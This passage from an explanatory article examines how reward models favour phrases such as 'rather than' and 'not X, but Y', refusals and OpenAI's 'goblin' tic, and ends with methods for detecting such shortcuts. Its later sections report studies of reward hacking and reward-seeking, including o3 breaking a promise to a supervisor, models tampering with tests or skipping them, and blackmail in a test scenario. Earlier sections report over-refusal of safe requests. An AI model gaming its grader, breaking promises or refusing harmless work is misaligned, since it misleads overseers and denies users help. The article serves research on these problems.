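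Training can amplify these weak preferences into a striking habit. Suppose a reward model learns the HelpSteer2 preference exactly, as a fixed bonus for answers containing "rather than". On the Bradley-Terry scale the bonus is log 1.37, or 0.31. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(0.31 / 0.1), or about 23. If 10% of the reference policy's answers contain the phrase, 72% of the optimal policy's answers will. With the HelpSteer3 preference, the share would be 49%. Real training may stop well short of the optimum, so the calculation shows only that a preference of this size would be large enough to produce such a habit.

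It also assumes that the raters liked the phrase itself. Answers with "rather than" may contain more careful reasoning, and the raters may have chosen them for that. Comparing whole answers can't separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the reasoning.

### The same sentence with and without the clause

To isolate the effect of the clause, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences with "rather than" from real papers, 90 of them from 2019. They scored each sentence with four open reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, presenting it as a chatbot's reply to a user who had given the previous sentence and asked for the next one. One sentence ends "we use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations", and they also scored a version that stops after "the largest configuration".

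All four models scored the full sentence higher on average. But deleting a clause also makes a sentence shorter and less informative, and reward models often favour longer text. The researchers therefore added a control that replaced the clause with one of the same length but without a contrast. In the example, the replacement might be "listed in the paper's main table".

| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Control minus deleted | Original minus control |
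|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

Between 54% and 70% of the bonus in the first column would go to any clause of that length, as the second column shows, so without the control the bonus for "rather than" would have looked much larger. The remainder is still substantial. If the scores are read as Bradley-Terry scores, a difference of 0.26 corresponds to a 56% chance of choosing the original over the control, and a difference of 1.13 to a 76% chance. The researchers also checked whether the original sentences scored higher because they sounded more positive, but the difference remained when sentiment was held fixed.

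The control does not establish the reason for the remaining bonus, because it changes the clause's content as well as its form. "Rather than summing across all configurations" identifies a method that the writers considered and rejected, and a reward model might score the sentence higher for that information. The replacement clauses may also fit their sentences less well, because Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them to fill a gap of a set length, whereas the original clauses were written as part of their sentences. Testing several different replacements per sentence would help separate these possibilities.

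The result is also weaker for older writing. On the sentences from 2019, only two of the four models clearly scored the original above the control. Ninety sentences may be too few to detect a small difference. Or the models may favour something about how writers use the phrase in 2026, when many have a chatbot's help.

### When the reward and the reader disagree

Rewarding "rather than" is a problem only if the reward exceeds the phrase's value to readers. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from and marked those that annoyed them. One marked 11.5% of the ordinary uses from 2026 and 1.6% of those from 2019, while the other marked 8.3% and none. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, and both had expected the recent ones to annoy them more.

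Three of the four reward models gave a larger bonus to the clauses that annoyed one of these readers than to the clauses that reader accepted, even when the clauses were the same length. For that reader, the proxy reward was highest where the true reward was low. This evidence is weak because it rests on 40 annoying sentences and the other reader's labels show no such pattern.

Repetition offers a more general reason for the reward and the reader to disagree. The median 2026 paper has six uses. If each has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one does is

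1 − (1 − 0.115)⁶ = 52%

A rater who compares two short chatbot answers may see the construction only once in each, where it can read as careful. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that preference data therefore favour the construction in individual answers but don't capture its harm across a long text or a whole literature. If they are right, models would learn the same habit even from perfectly accurate labels.

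### Sorting needed corrections from unneeded ones

Readers differ in whether the construction annoys them, and a high rate alone doesn't show that a model misuses it, because sometimes a reader does need correcting. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined whether the context called for each use of the Mandarin form *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") in 5,285 answers from five commercial models to Chinese prompts.

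Their decision tree starts with faults. A use is defective if it rejects something true or contradicts itself, if it attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it, or if it disrupts the reader's understanding. A use without such faults is substantive if it passes three further tests:

- The sentence really does reject one thing and put another in its place.
- Something in the context gives a reason to bring up the rejected alternative.
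- Rejecting it tells the reader something that the answer has not already established.

A use that fails any of these tests is optional, meaning correct but unneeded. In one of their examples, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", the negation is substantive if the user has just complained that a new CPU didn't help, but optional if nobody has mentioned the CPU or the answer has already ruled it out.

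Of 307 uses by the models, 45.9% were substantive, 52.8% were optional and only 1.3% were defective. A reward model that checked only for errors would therefore penalise almost none of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned the labels and the researchers audited them. The distinctions are hard even for people to draw. Two annotators with a background in linguistics agreed on the main category in 77 of 100 cases.

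For the same amount of text, the models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did in a collection of human writing. A larger share of the human uses were substantive (63.6%, compared with 45.9% for the models). The human figures are rough because the collection contains only 38 uses, of which the researchers could classify 33, and its writers were answering different prompts. With so few cases, the gap between the two shares is only about twice its standard error.

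### Five reward models and two judges

Peng and colleagues next edited the models' answers and scored the versions with five reward models. One edit turned "not X, but Y" into "Y, not X", and another kept only Y. Among optional uses, three reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original above the reversed version in 68% to 77% of untied pairs. ArmoRM favoured the original less strongly, and InternLM2 favoured the reversed version.

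To rule out differences in general quality, the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs that another language model had scored equally for quality. This subset includes both needed and unneeded uses of negation. The percentages again exclude ties.

| Reward model | Original beats "Y, not X" | Original beats Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
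| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

Each percentage is based on 41 to 57 pairs, so a difference of a few points from 50% means little. Skywork also gave both members the same score in 26 of the 67 pairs in the first comparison.

Reversing the order avoids the main weakness of the English test, because both versions contain the same alternatives and nearly the same words. But both also contain a "not", so a preference for the original is a preference for rejecting first and asserting second. Deleting the rejected half removes the negation, but it also shortens the text and cuts content. Neither comparison reveals a bonus for the word "not" like the one SNLI classifiers learned. The evidence suggests a bonus for a rhetorical form, and that bonus varies between reward models. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B appears in both studies and favoured the construction in both languages.

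Developers also use language models as judges, so Peng and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol to compare the same versions. They converted the verdicts to a scale on which 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original. Claude's average against the version with Y alone was 0.630 when nothing in the context had raised the rejected alternative, and 0.632 when the correction was needed. GPT-6.1-sol's preference was much weaker, at 0.519 for unprompted corrections and about the same for needed ones.

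One answer, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, said the title came not because Messi had finally won, but because he had earned redemption through twenty years of effort. Nobody had suggested the first explanation. The judge preferred this version, calling the sentence "slightly odd logically" but praising it for reading "smoothly and passionately".

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also assigned the labels, so it can distinguish needed from unneeded corrections, at least roughly, when given the criteria. But it showed no sign of using that ability when asked which answer was better. If a developer used such a judge to produce preference data, the data would favour the construction wherever it appeared and give a reward model no signal about when a correction is useful.

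### Does training raise the rate?

The studies seem to disagree about whether training makes generators use the construction more. Peng and colleagues tested open models saved at successive stages of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The Mandarin construction became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five model families, and rose again after DPO in both families that had a DPO version.

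Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested one of those two families, Tülu 3, in its 8-billion-parameter version. Given titles from 2019, the model wrote "rather than" 0.04 times per 1,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.09 times after DPO and 0.04 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Given titles from 2026, the rates after the same stages were 0.44, 0.22 and 0.21. The researchers found no evidence in these rates that the later stages add the phrase.

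The conflict is smaller than it looks. In Tülu 3, the Mandarin rate rose after DPO by 0.154 uses per 10,000 characters, or one extra use in about 65,000 characters. The commercial models' rates ranged from 1.10 to 3.13 on the same measure. Some of the increases are also fragile. In another family, OLMo 2, the rise after supervised fine-tuning becomes a fall when answers that hit the length limit are left out. The English test had little power to detect a small change, because the first drafts from the three Tülu stages contain only 23, 21 and 26 uses of "rather than". It could easily have missed a rise of a third, though probably not a doubling.

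Tülu 3's preference data also give little reason to expect a large rise. In the English pairs, the odds ratio was 1.09 for "rather than" and 0.81 for "not X but Y". In Mandarin, Peng and colleagues found the construction in 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones, out of nearly 272,000 pairs. After they adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33) for Tülu 3 and 1.04 (0.84 to 1.29) for OLMo 2. Chosen answers contained the construction more often largely because they were longer.

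That makes it harder to attribute the Mandarin rise to a preference for the phrase. Longer answers alone wouldn't explain the rise, since the researchers measured uses per character. DPO might have encouraged a generally more emphatic style that uses the construction more often, but neither study tests this.

Both groups found that open models use the construction far less than commercial ones. Ten of the twelve open versions that Peng and colleagues tested fell below 0.5 uses per 10,000 Chinese characters, about half the human rate. So preference training by itself doesn't produce a strong habit. If it causes the habit in commercial models, the reason must lie in data or objectives that their developers have not published.

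### Rival explanations

The oldest explanation is that models copy the construction from the text they are first trained on. Boggia suggests that the web's many advertisements and motivational posts contribute, but doesn't measure their effect and considers preference training a more important cause. Oremus reports another theory, that "This is not just" is a safe way to begin a sentence because the model can give the obvious description first and choose the harder words later. Both ideas apply to nearly every language model, so neither explains why GPT-4o and Tülu 3 rarely wrote "rather than" while later commercial models used it very often.

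A variation on the first theory fits the timing better. Newer models train partly on text that earlier models wrote, which contains more of the construction, so each generation could use it more than the last. This would explain why the construction spread and persisted, but something else must have started it.

Zamaraeva and colleagues favour an explanation based on honesty. Developers want models to avoid overclaiming, and a model can easily appear careful by naming a stronger claim and disclaiming it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Two language models classified samples of the phrase. They labelled 19 of GPT-5.6-sol's 67 uses as disclaimers of this kind, and none of the uses from the 2019 papers or GPT-4o.

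UltraFeedback provides a direct test because the models that generated its answers were given a randomly chosen principle each time, such as helpfulness or honesty. Compared with an instruction to be helpful, an instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, and lowered the odds of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Since the principles were random, the instruction caused these differences. The evidence is weakened by the fact that asking models to state how confident they were, which should also encourage careful claims, raised the odds of none of these forms. The experiment also used models from 2023 and changed only their instructions, so it doesn't show what happens when models are trained to be honest.

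In *It's Not Just X. It's Y*, a 2026 essay for Cybernetic Forests, Eryk Salvaggio instead suspects reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Two friends trying to remember when they saw a strange dog might reason that it wasn't Thursday, it was Wednesday, and then correct themselves again. A model that reaches right answers this way would learn to produce more such language. The timing fits, because GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol reason before they answer. But Salvaggio offers no data, and this kind of training did not raise Tülu 3's rate of "rather than". Tülu 3 is only one small model from an earlier generation, though, so its result is weak evidence about today's much longer training.

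A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Why do LLMs so often say "It's not an X, it's a Y"?* (2025), guesses that the rejected answers cause the problem. If the chosen answers are polished and the rejected ones are plain, every stylistic device will be more common in the chosen answers, even if raters don't care about any of these devices. The reward model would then learn the construction as a shortcut in the strict sense. The odds ratios in the human-rated datasets, which control only for length, are consistent with this explanation, but also with raters actually liking the construction.

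### The experiment that would decide

Peng and colleagues describe an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would start several training runs from the same fine-tuned model, with the same prompts, mix of data and amount of training. The runs would differ only in matched edits to the preference pairs that contain the construction. In one run, for example, the chosen answers could keep "not X, but Y", while in another they could contain only Y. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

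If a preference for the construction causes the habit, the runs should end with clearly different rates of the construction. If the rates rise equally in all of them, the cause must be something the runs share, such as the starting model or a general push towards emphatic writing. The researchers would also need to apply the decision tree to the outputs, because training might change how often the model makes a correction without changing how often one is needed.

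Editing the existing Mandarin pairs would probably have little effect on training, because only 161 of the nearly 544,000 answers in the Tülu 3 data contain the construction. The researchers would have to add many more such pairs or use a more common English form. They would also need a model that acquires the habit, and Zamaraeva and colleagues note that they do not yet have access to one whose training history is fully known. With such a model, the same design could test the honesty explanation by changing what raters are told to look for, and Salvaggio's explanation by adding or removing the training on checkable problems.

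### Refusals

Refusals such as "I can't help with that" are also full of negation, and the reason to reward them is more obvious. A flat refusal is a safe pick for a rater who must choose the less harmful of two replies to a dangerous request. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on training models with AI feedback, describes evasive replies as completely harmless. It reports that earlier models trained on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness often gave canned answers like "I can't answer that" on sensitive subjects. The researchers suspected that these models became more evasive as reward training continued. When they told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful of two similarly harmless replies, the evasive models' harmlessness ratings declined late in training.

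In this case the labels were correct for the question the raters answered. A refusal is usually harmless, but it is useless if the request was harmless too. The guitar example is different because the word "not" may fail to produce a contradiction.

The cue for refusing can also be in the prompt. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that training on a public dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless responses made models refuse more requests, including safe ones. It attributes the unnecessary refusals to words over-represented in the harmlessness part of the data, such as terms for demographic groups. Lambert gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a computer process and gets a refusal. Such failures were prominent in models from 2023, especially Llama 2's chat versions. Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training method itself, and notes that developers have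 since gained better control over the results.

According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), some safety classifiers treat refusal phrases as evidence that a reply is harmless, because refusals in their training data are almost never labelled "harmful". A generator trained on such a classifier's scores could score well by refusing. But published work does not appear to have tested whether the negation in these phrases matters, for instance by comparing "I can't help with that" with an equally firm refusal that contains no negation word.

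Developers can offset a reward for refusing with a reward for answering. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does this on harmless prompts by averaging two scores, one from the Llama-based Skywork reward model, which rates helpfulness, and one from a language model that checks for refusals. The Skywork model gave "rather than" the largest bonus in the English test, so training with it could reduce refusals while encouraging corrective phrases, a side effect that would be easy to measure.

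## Does a rewarded word stay where it was rewarded?

OpenAI found that rewarding a playful style in ChatGPT also encouraged talk of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of a word-level reward shortcut in a deployed product, and it traces how the habit spread from one setting to others and from one model to the next.

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

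Most of the goblins came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style. Choosing it gave the model a standing instruction to be playful, to undercut pretension and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is

(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) = 78

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

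A playful instruction could explain some of this without any fault in the reward. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. An unbiased reward would do so in about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but at least 21 are needed to produce 76.2% (16 out of 21). If there were 21 independent datasets, an unbiased reward would favour the creature outputs in 16 or more of them only 1.3% of the time.

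### Why the reward liked creatures

OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured creatures, or what kind of scorer produced it. If the scorer was trained on examples of nerdy writing, fantasy creatures may have been common in the good examples, much as "cat" was common in SNLI's contradictions. If the scorer was a language model that compared outputs with a description of the personality, it may have given higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins because the description called for whimsy.

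The scorer may instead have given no credit for the word itself. Outputs that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, so "goblin" may have spread because it appeared alongside what was rewarded, much as reliance on hints did in the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues. OpenAI's comparison of different outputs can't rule this out. OpenAI also doesn't report how much higher the scores were, so we can't predict how fast the habit should have grown.

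### How the habit reached other prompts

The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of creatures increased under that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. This could not happen in a policy that stored separate probabilities for each prompt. Soubki and colleagues trained a toy policy of that type, with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each. Rewarding an output to one prompt leaves the probabilities for the other 511 unchanged.

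In a simple model, the log-odds of a goblin are u under an ordinary prompt and u + v under the Nerdy prompt. Training under the Nerdy prompt can earn more reward by increasing u, v or both. If it adds a to u and b to v, it multiplies the odds of a goblin by exp(a + b) with the Nerdy prompt and by exp(a) without it. If a and b had been equal, a ninefold rise in the odds with the prompt would have come with only a threefold rise without it. The rises were nearly equal, so b was close to zero and almost all of the learning went into u, which the prompts share.

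The spread would still have been easy to miss. If, for example, the Nerdy rate had risen from one response in 1,000 to one in 100 and stayed 78 times the rate elsewhere, the rate elsewhere would have risen from one in 78,000 to one in 7,800. Someone reading a few hundred ordinary answers would probably have seen no goblins before or after the rise.

OpenAI cautiously concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. It does not report a run without the Nerdy reward, so another reward that happened to favor mentions of creatures could have contributed.

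Useful habits can spread too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved scores on several alignment benchmarks. After 100 steps of GRPO on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the traits also improved in subject areas outside the training, and the model better resisted prompts that pushed it into a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tested, so how far the traits spread seems to depend on the model and the training data.

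### How the habit reached the next model

The word "goblin" also spread through training data, because developers often fine-tune a model on text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

Imitation alone would roughly copy the rate of goblins in the data. The rate grows if developers pick high-scoring outputs to imitate, or if they follow the imitation with another round of reward training. If each new model's reference policy has already learned the raised rate, every round under the same reward multiplies the odds of the word by exp(Δ/β), so n rounds multiply them by exp(nΔ/β). With a reward gap Δ of 0.1 and β = 0.1, the factor is 2.7 after one round and 20 after three. The KL penalty does not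 prevent this build-up, because each round measures the distance from a reference policy that already produces the word at the raised rate.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is good evidence that the habit can outlast the personality that started it. It is weaker evidence about the role of the fine-tuning data, because GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, and the faulty reward may still have been in use.

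OpenAI's account confirms that a verbal tic can end up in a later model's fine-tuning data, which makes it more plausible that "rather than" passed from one commercial model to the next this way. But nobody has published a comparable search for corrective phrases.

### What OpenAI fixed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bars the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. This suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for running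 Codex without the instruction.

OpenAI does not report how a model trained after all these changes behaves, and there is some reason to doubt that filtering is enough. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Two of these traits, confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, came largely from the teacher model, which had written the answers used for fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the remaining data carry the traits, but one of their hypotheses is that filters miss very mild versions. For goblins, those might be answers with the same whimsical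 tone but no creature.

The word "goblin" is easy to filter out of training data because few answers need it. Deleting every training example with "not" would remove a large part of ordinary English. If the model were instead told to use "not X, but Y" only when relevant, it would still have to determine when a correction is needed.

### From a verbal habit to reward-seeking

Some researchers suspect that small shortcuts, even ones as harmless as inserting a stray "goblin", can lead to worse behaviour. Wang and colleagues divide reward hacking into four levels. A policy may exploit surface features such as length, produce reasoning that looks sound but played no part in reaching the answer, exploit the judge's biases, or tamper with the tests and tools that measure its performance. They argue that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of treating the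 evaluator as a target separate from the task.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call that strategy reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, meaning whatever scores its outputs, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require this. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about how it is scored. The goblin habit could easily be reward hacking without reward-seeking too.

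To tell a fixed habit from reward-seeking, one can change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues did this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Each read about 20 million tokens. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate a model in the text. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

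gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when the grader likes loops

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the users.

The method had to set two parties' preferences against each other. In early trials with only one party's preferences, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions. With two opposing parties, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was meant to please, at least on short Python tasks.

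The researchers then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to widen during the run. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

They also tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without breaking that promise.

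| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the table, "told" refers to the fine-tuning documents, which also attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The gap between the two columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so it already usually broke promises, and the documents about honesty produced the gap.

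Training that directly taught reward hacking also had a large effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less, and Redwood had judged that it had internalised hacking less strongly.

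Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Its training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the original result may depend on something particular to o3.

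### When a general strategy beats a fixed habit

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, 2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across all of them, such as reward-seeking. Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary where it begins to dominate is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and training diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

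The growth equation for a single choice gives a rough idea of why. The time a rare behaviour needs to reach 50% is approximately proportional to one over its starting odds. Suppose training is split equally among N kinds of task, each with its own shortcut. Each shortcut gets only 1/N of the training, while a general strategy that works on every task gets all of it. If the rewards are equal, the general strategy can start about N times rarer and still reach 50% first. When the shortcuts start at 1% and the general strategy at 0.01%, this happens if there are more than about 93 kinds of task.

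This argument does not apply to a bonus for negation. If one reward model gives "not" the same bonus on every prompt, a policy can earn the bonus every time by adding the word, and it gains nothing by working out what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking helps when graders reward different things, because no fixed habit then suits them all. A chatbot trained with many reward models, some rewarding corrective negation and some penalising it, would be closer to that situation.

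### Misalignment that follows from hacking

Other experiments have tested for broader misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports such misalignment in open models, including Olmo-7b, at rates that varied with the setup. Misalignment was more common in runs where the model reasoned about the hack, but those runs also lacked a penalty, so the reasoning may not have been the cause.

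If knowingly cheating is what spreads, a negation habit is very different from the behaviour in these experiments. A model that exploits a test suite can often recognise that it hasn't done the task, and its written reasoning sometimes acknowledges this. Writing "not X, but Y" breaks no rule, and the sentence is usually true. The guitar policy is more like exploiting a test suite, since "Nobody is singing" fails the task, but a small generator could learn to write it without representing a grader.

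Knowledge about reward models could narrow that distance. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which models learned from documents what reward models prefer and then acted on those preferences. A reward-seeking chatbot might use "rather than" because it had learned from published research that reward models favour the phrase.

Researchers could test this by replacing list comprehensions with corrective negation in the two-party design. If a chatbot wrote "not X, but Y" equally often regardless of which party it believed liked the construction, the phrase would be a fixed habit. If the chatbot followed what it believed the grader liked, even when it believed users preferred the opposite, the phrase would be a sign of reward-seeking. No one appears to have published such a test.

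## How can the shortcut be detected?

OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward only after users had seen them. Developers can look for a shortcut much earlier by checking the data that will train the reward model, the finished reward model, and the policy while it trains. The data checks take the least effort, but they can show only that a shortcut is likely.

### Before training the reward model

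A developer can start by measuring how strongly each word predicts the label. One measure is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding the word in texts with the label by the odds of finding it in the other texts. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, computed odds ratios for a sample of MultiNLI with equal numbers of each label. A negation word appeared in 31.6% of the contradictory hypotheses, and 53% of the hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions. Per 1,000 pairs, that means about 105 contradictions with a negation word and 228 without, and 93 other pairs with one and 574 without. The odds ratio is

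(105 / 228) / (93 / 574) = 2.8

which matches their figure of 2.86 apart from rounding.

The odds ratio depends heavily on the word list. The MultiNLI counts for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" give a ratio of 7.4. Ravuru and Srivastava's list leaves out "nobody" and adds "not" and contractions such as "don't", which seem to be weaker evidence of contradiction. A developer should therefore compute the ratio for each word as well as for the group.

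The next check is to train a classifier on input that lacks something the task requires, as Gururangan and colleagues did when they hid the premise. For preference data, one can hide the prompt and train the classifier to predict which of two answers the rater chose. Accuracy above 50% may be harmless, because a clear, well-written answer often looks better even without the question. Deleting the negation words and retraining is more informative. If accuracy drops, those words were helping to predict the choice. Even then, a reward model that sees the prompt may not use them. Srikanth and Rudinger gave this warning in the title of a 2022 paper, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

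The developer can also compare chosen with rejected answers directly, but has to control for length. Suppose that every pair has one answer of 100 words and one of 200, that 40% of the short answers and 64% of the long ones contain "not", and that raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time without caring about "not" at all. Among pairs in which only one answer contains the word, raters will pick that answer 54.5% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.2. To remove this effect, one can fit

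P(A chosen) = σ(a × [cue in A − cue in B] + b × [log length of A − log length of B])

where "cue in A" is 1 if answer A contains a negation word and 0 otherwise. The odds ratio for two answers of equal length is then exp(a), which in this example would be 1.

Test data need the same checks. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to RewardBench 2 and found that apologetic refusals in its safety section had an odds ratio of 161, and every answer containing one was correct. A reward model that gave points for "I'm sorry, but I can't" would do well on those questions, so a high safety score does not rule out that shortcut.

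### The four-cell test

The most direct test of a trained reward model is to sort examples by whether they contain a negation word and whether they have the wanted property, then report accuracy for each of the four combinations. The guitar example includes one sentence for each combination, from "Nobody is on the stage" to "Somebody is singing".

The table shows an invented classifier tested on 10,000 pairs, divided among the cells in the same proportions as MultiNLI's training data.

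| Negation word | Really a contradiction | Pairs | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 541 | 536 | 99.1% |
| yes | no | 170 | 34 | 20.0% |
| no | yes | 2,789 | 2,650 | 95.0% |
| no | no | 6,500 | 6,280 | 96.6% |
| All pairs | | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95.0% |

The classifier is 95% accurate overall, but it mislabels 80% of harmless sentences as contradictions when they contain a negation word, compared with 3.4% when they don't. Ravuru and Srivastava use this kind of comparison to choose which cues to study more closely. If a policy learned to put a negation in every output, and 30% of those outputs were real contradictions, the classifier would label about 44% of all outputs correctly (0.30 × 99.1% + 0.70 × 20.0%).

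The failing cell is also the smallest, so an ordinary test set may contain too few examples to measure it. A test set of 1,000 pairs would have about 17 in that cell. Measuring a cell's accuracy to within five percentage points takes up to about 400 examples, so a developer will usually have to write or collect most of them.

When a generator's task is to negate a sentence, its reward model can be tested on whether it recognizes that the main claim is denied. The test needs sentences like "A woman who is not wearing a hat is playing a guitar", which contains "not" but doesn't deny that she is playing. It also needs sentences like "It is false that a woman is playing a guitar", where the claim is denied without the word "not". Without such examples, a model that only looks for "not" would pass the test.

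In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, one of which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. They paired correct and incorrect answers with either direct or hedged wording ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is"). A sound reward model should rank the direct correct answer first, followed by the hedged correct, hedged incorrect and direct incorrect answers. All five models instead preferred direct incorrect answers to hedged incorrect ones. They also chose the correct answer over an incorrect one less often when the correct answer was hedged, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

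### Margin shift and flip rate

The four-cell test compares different sentences, which may differ in more than the negation. Minimal pairs avoid this by changing only the cue. A reward model's margin on a preference pair is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A tester can add a negation to the rejected answer in a way that makes it no better, and measure the change:

margin shift = [r(x, chosen) − r(x, edited)] − [r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)]

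The chosen answer's score cancels, so the shift equals r(x, rejected) − r(x, edited). A negative shift means that adding the negation raised the rejected answer's score. The flip rate is the share of pairs ranked correctly before the edit that the model ranks wrongly after it.

Suppose a classifier gives 0.6 to "The woman is asleep" and 0.1 to "Somebody is singing". Changing "somebody" to "nobody" raises the second score to 0.9. The margin goes from 0.5 to −0.3, a shift of −0.8, and the second sentence now ranks first.

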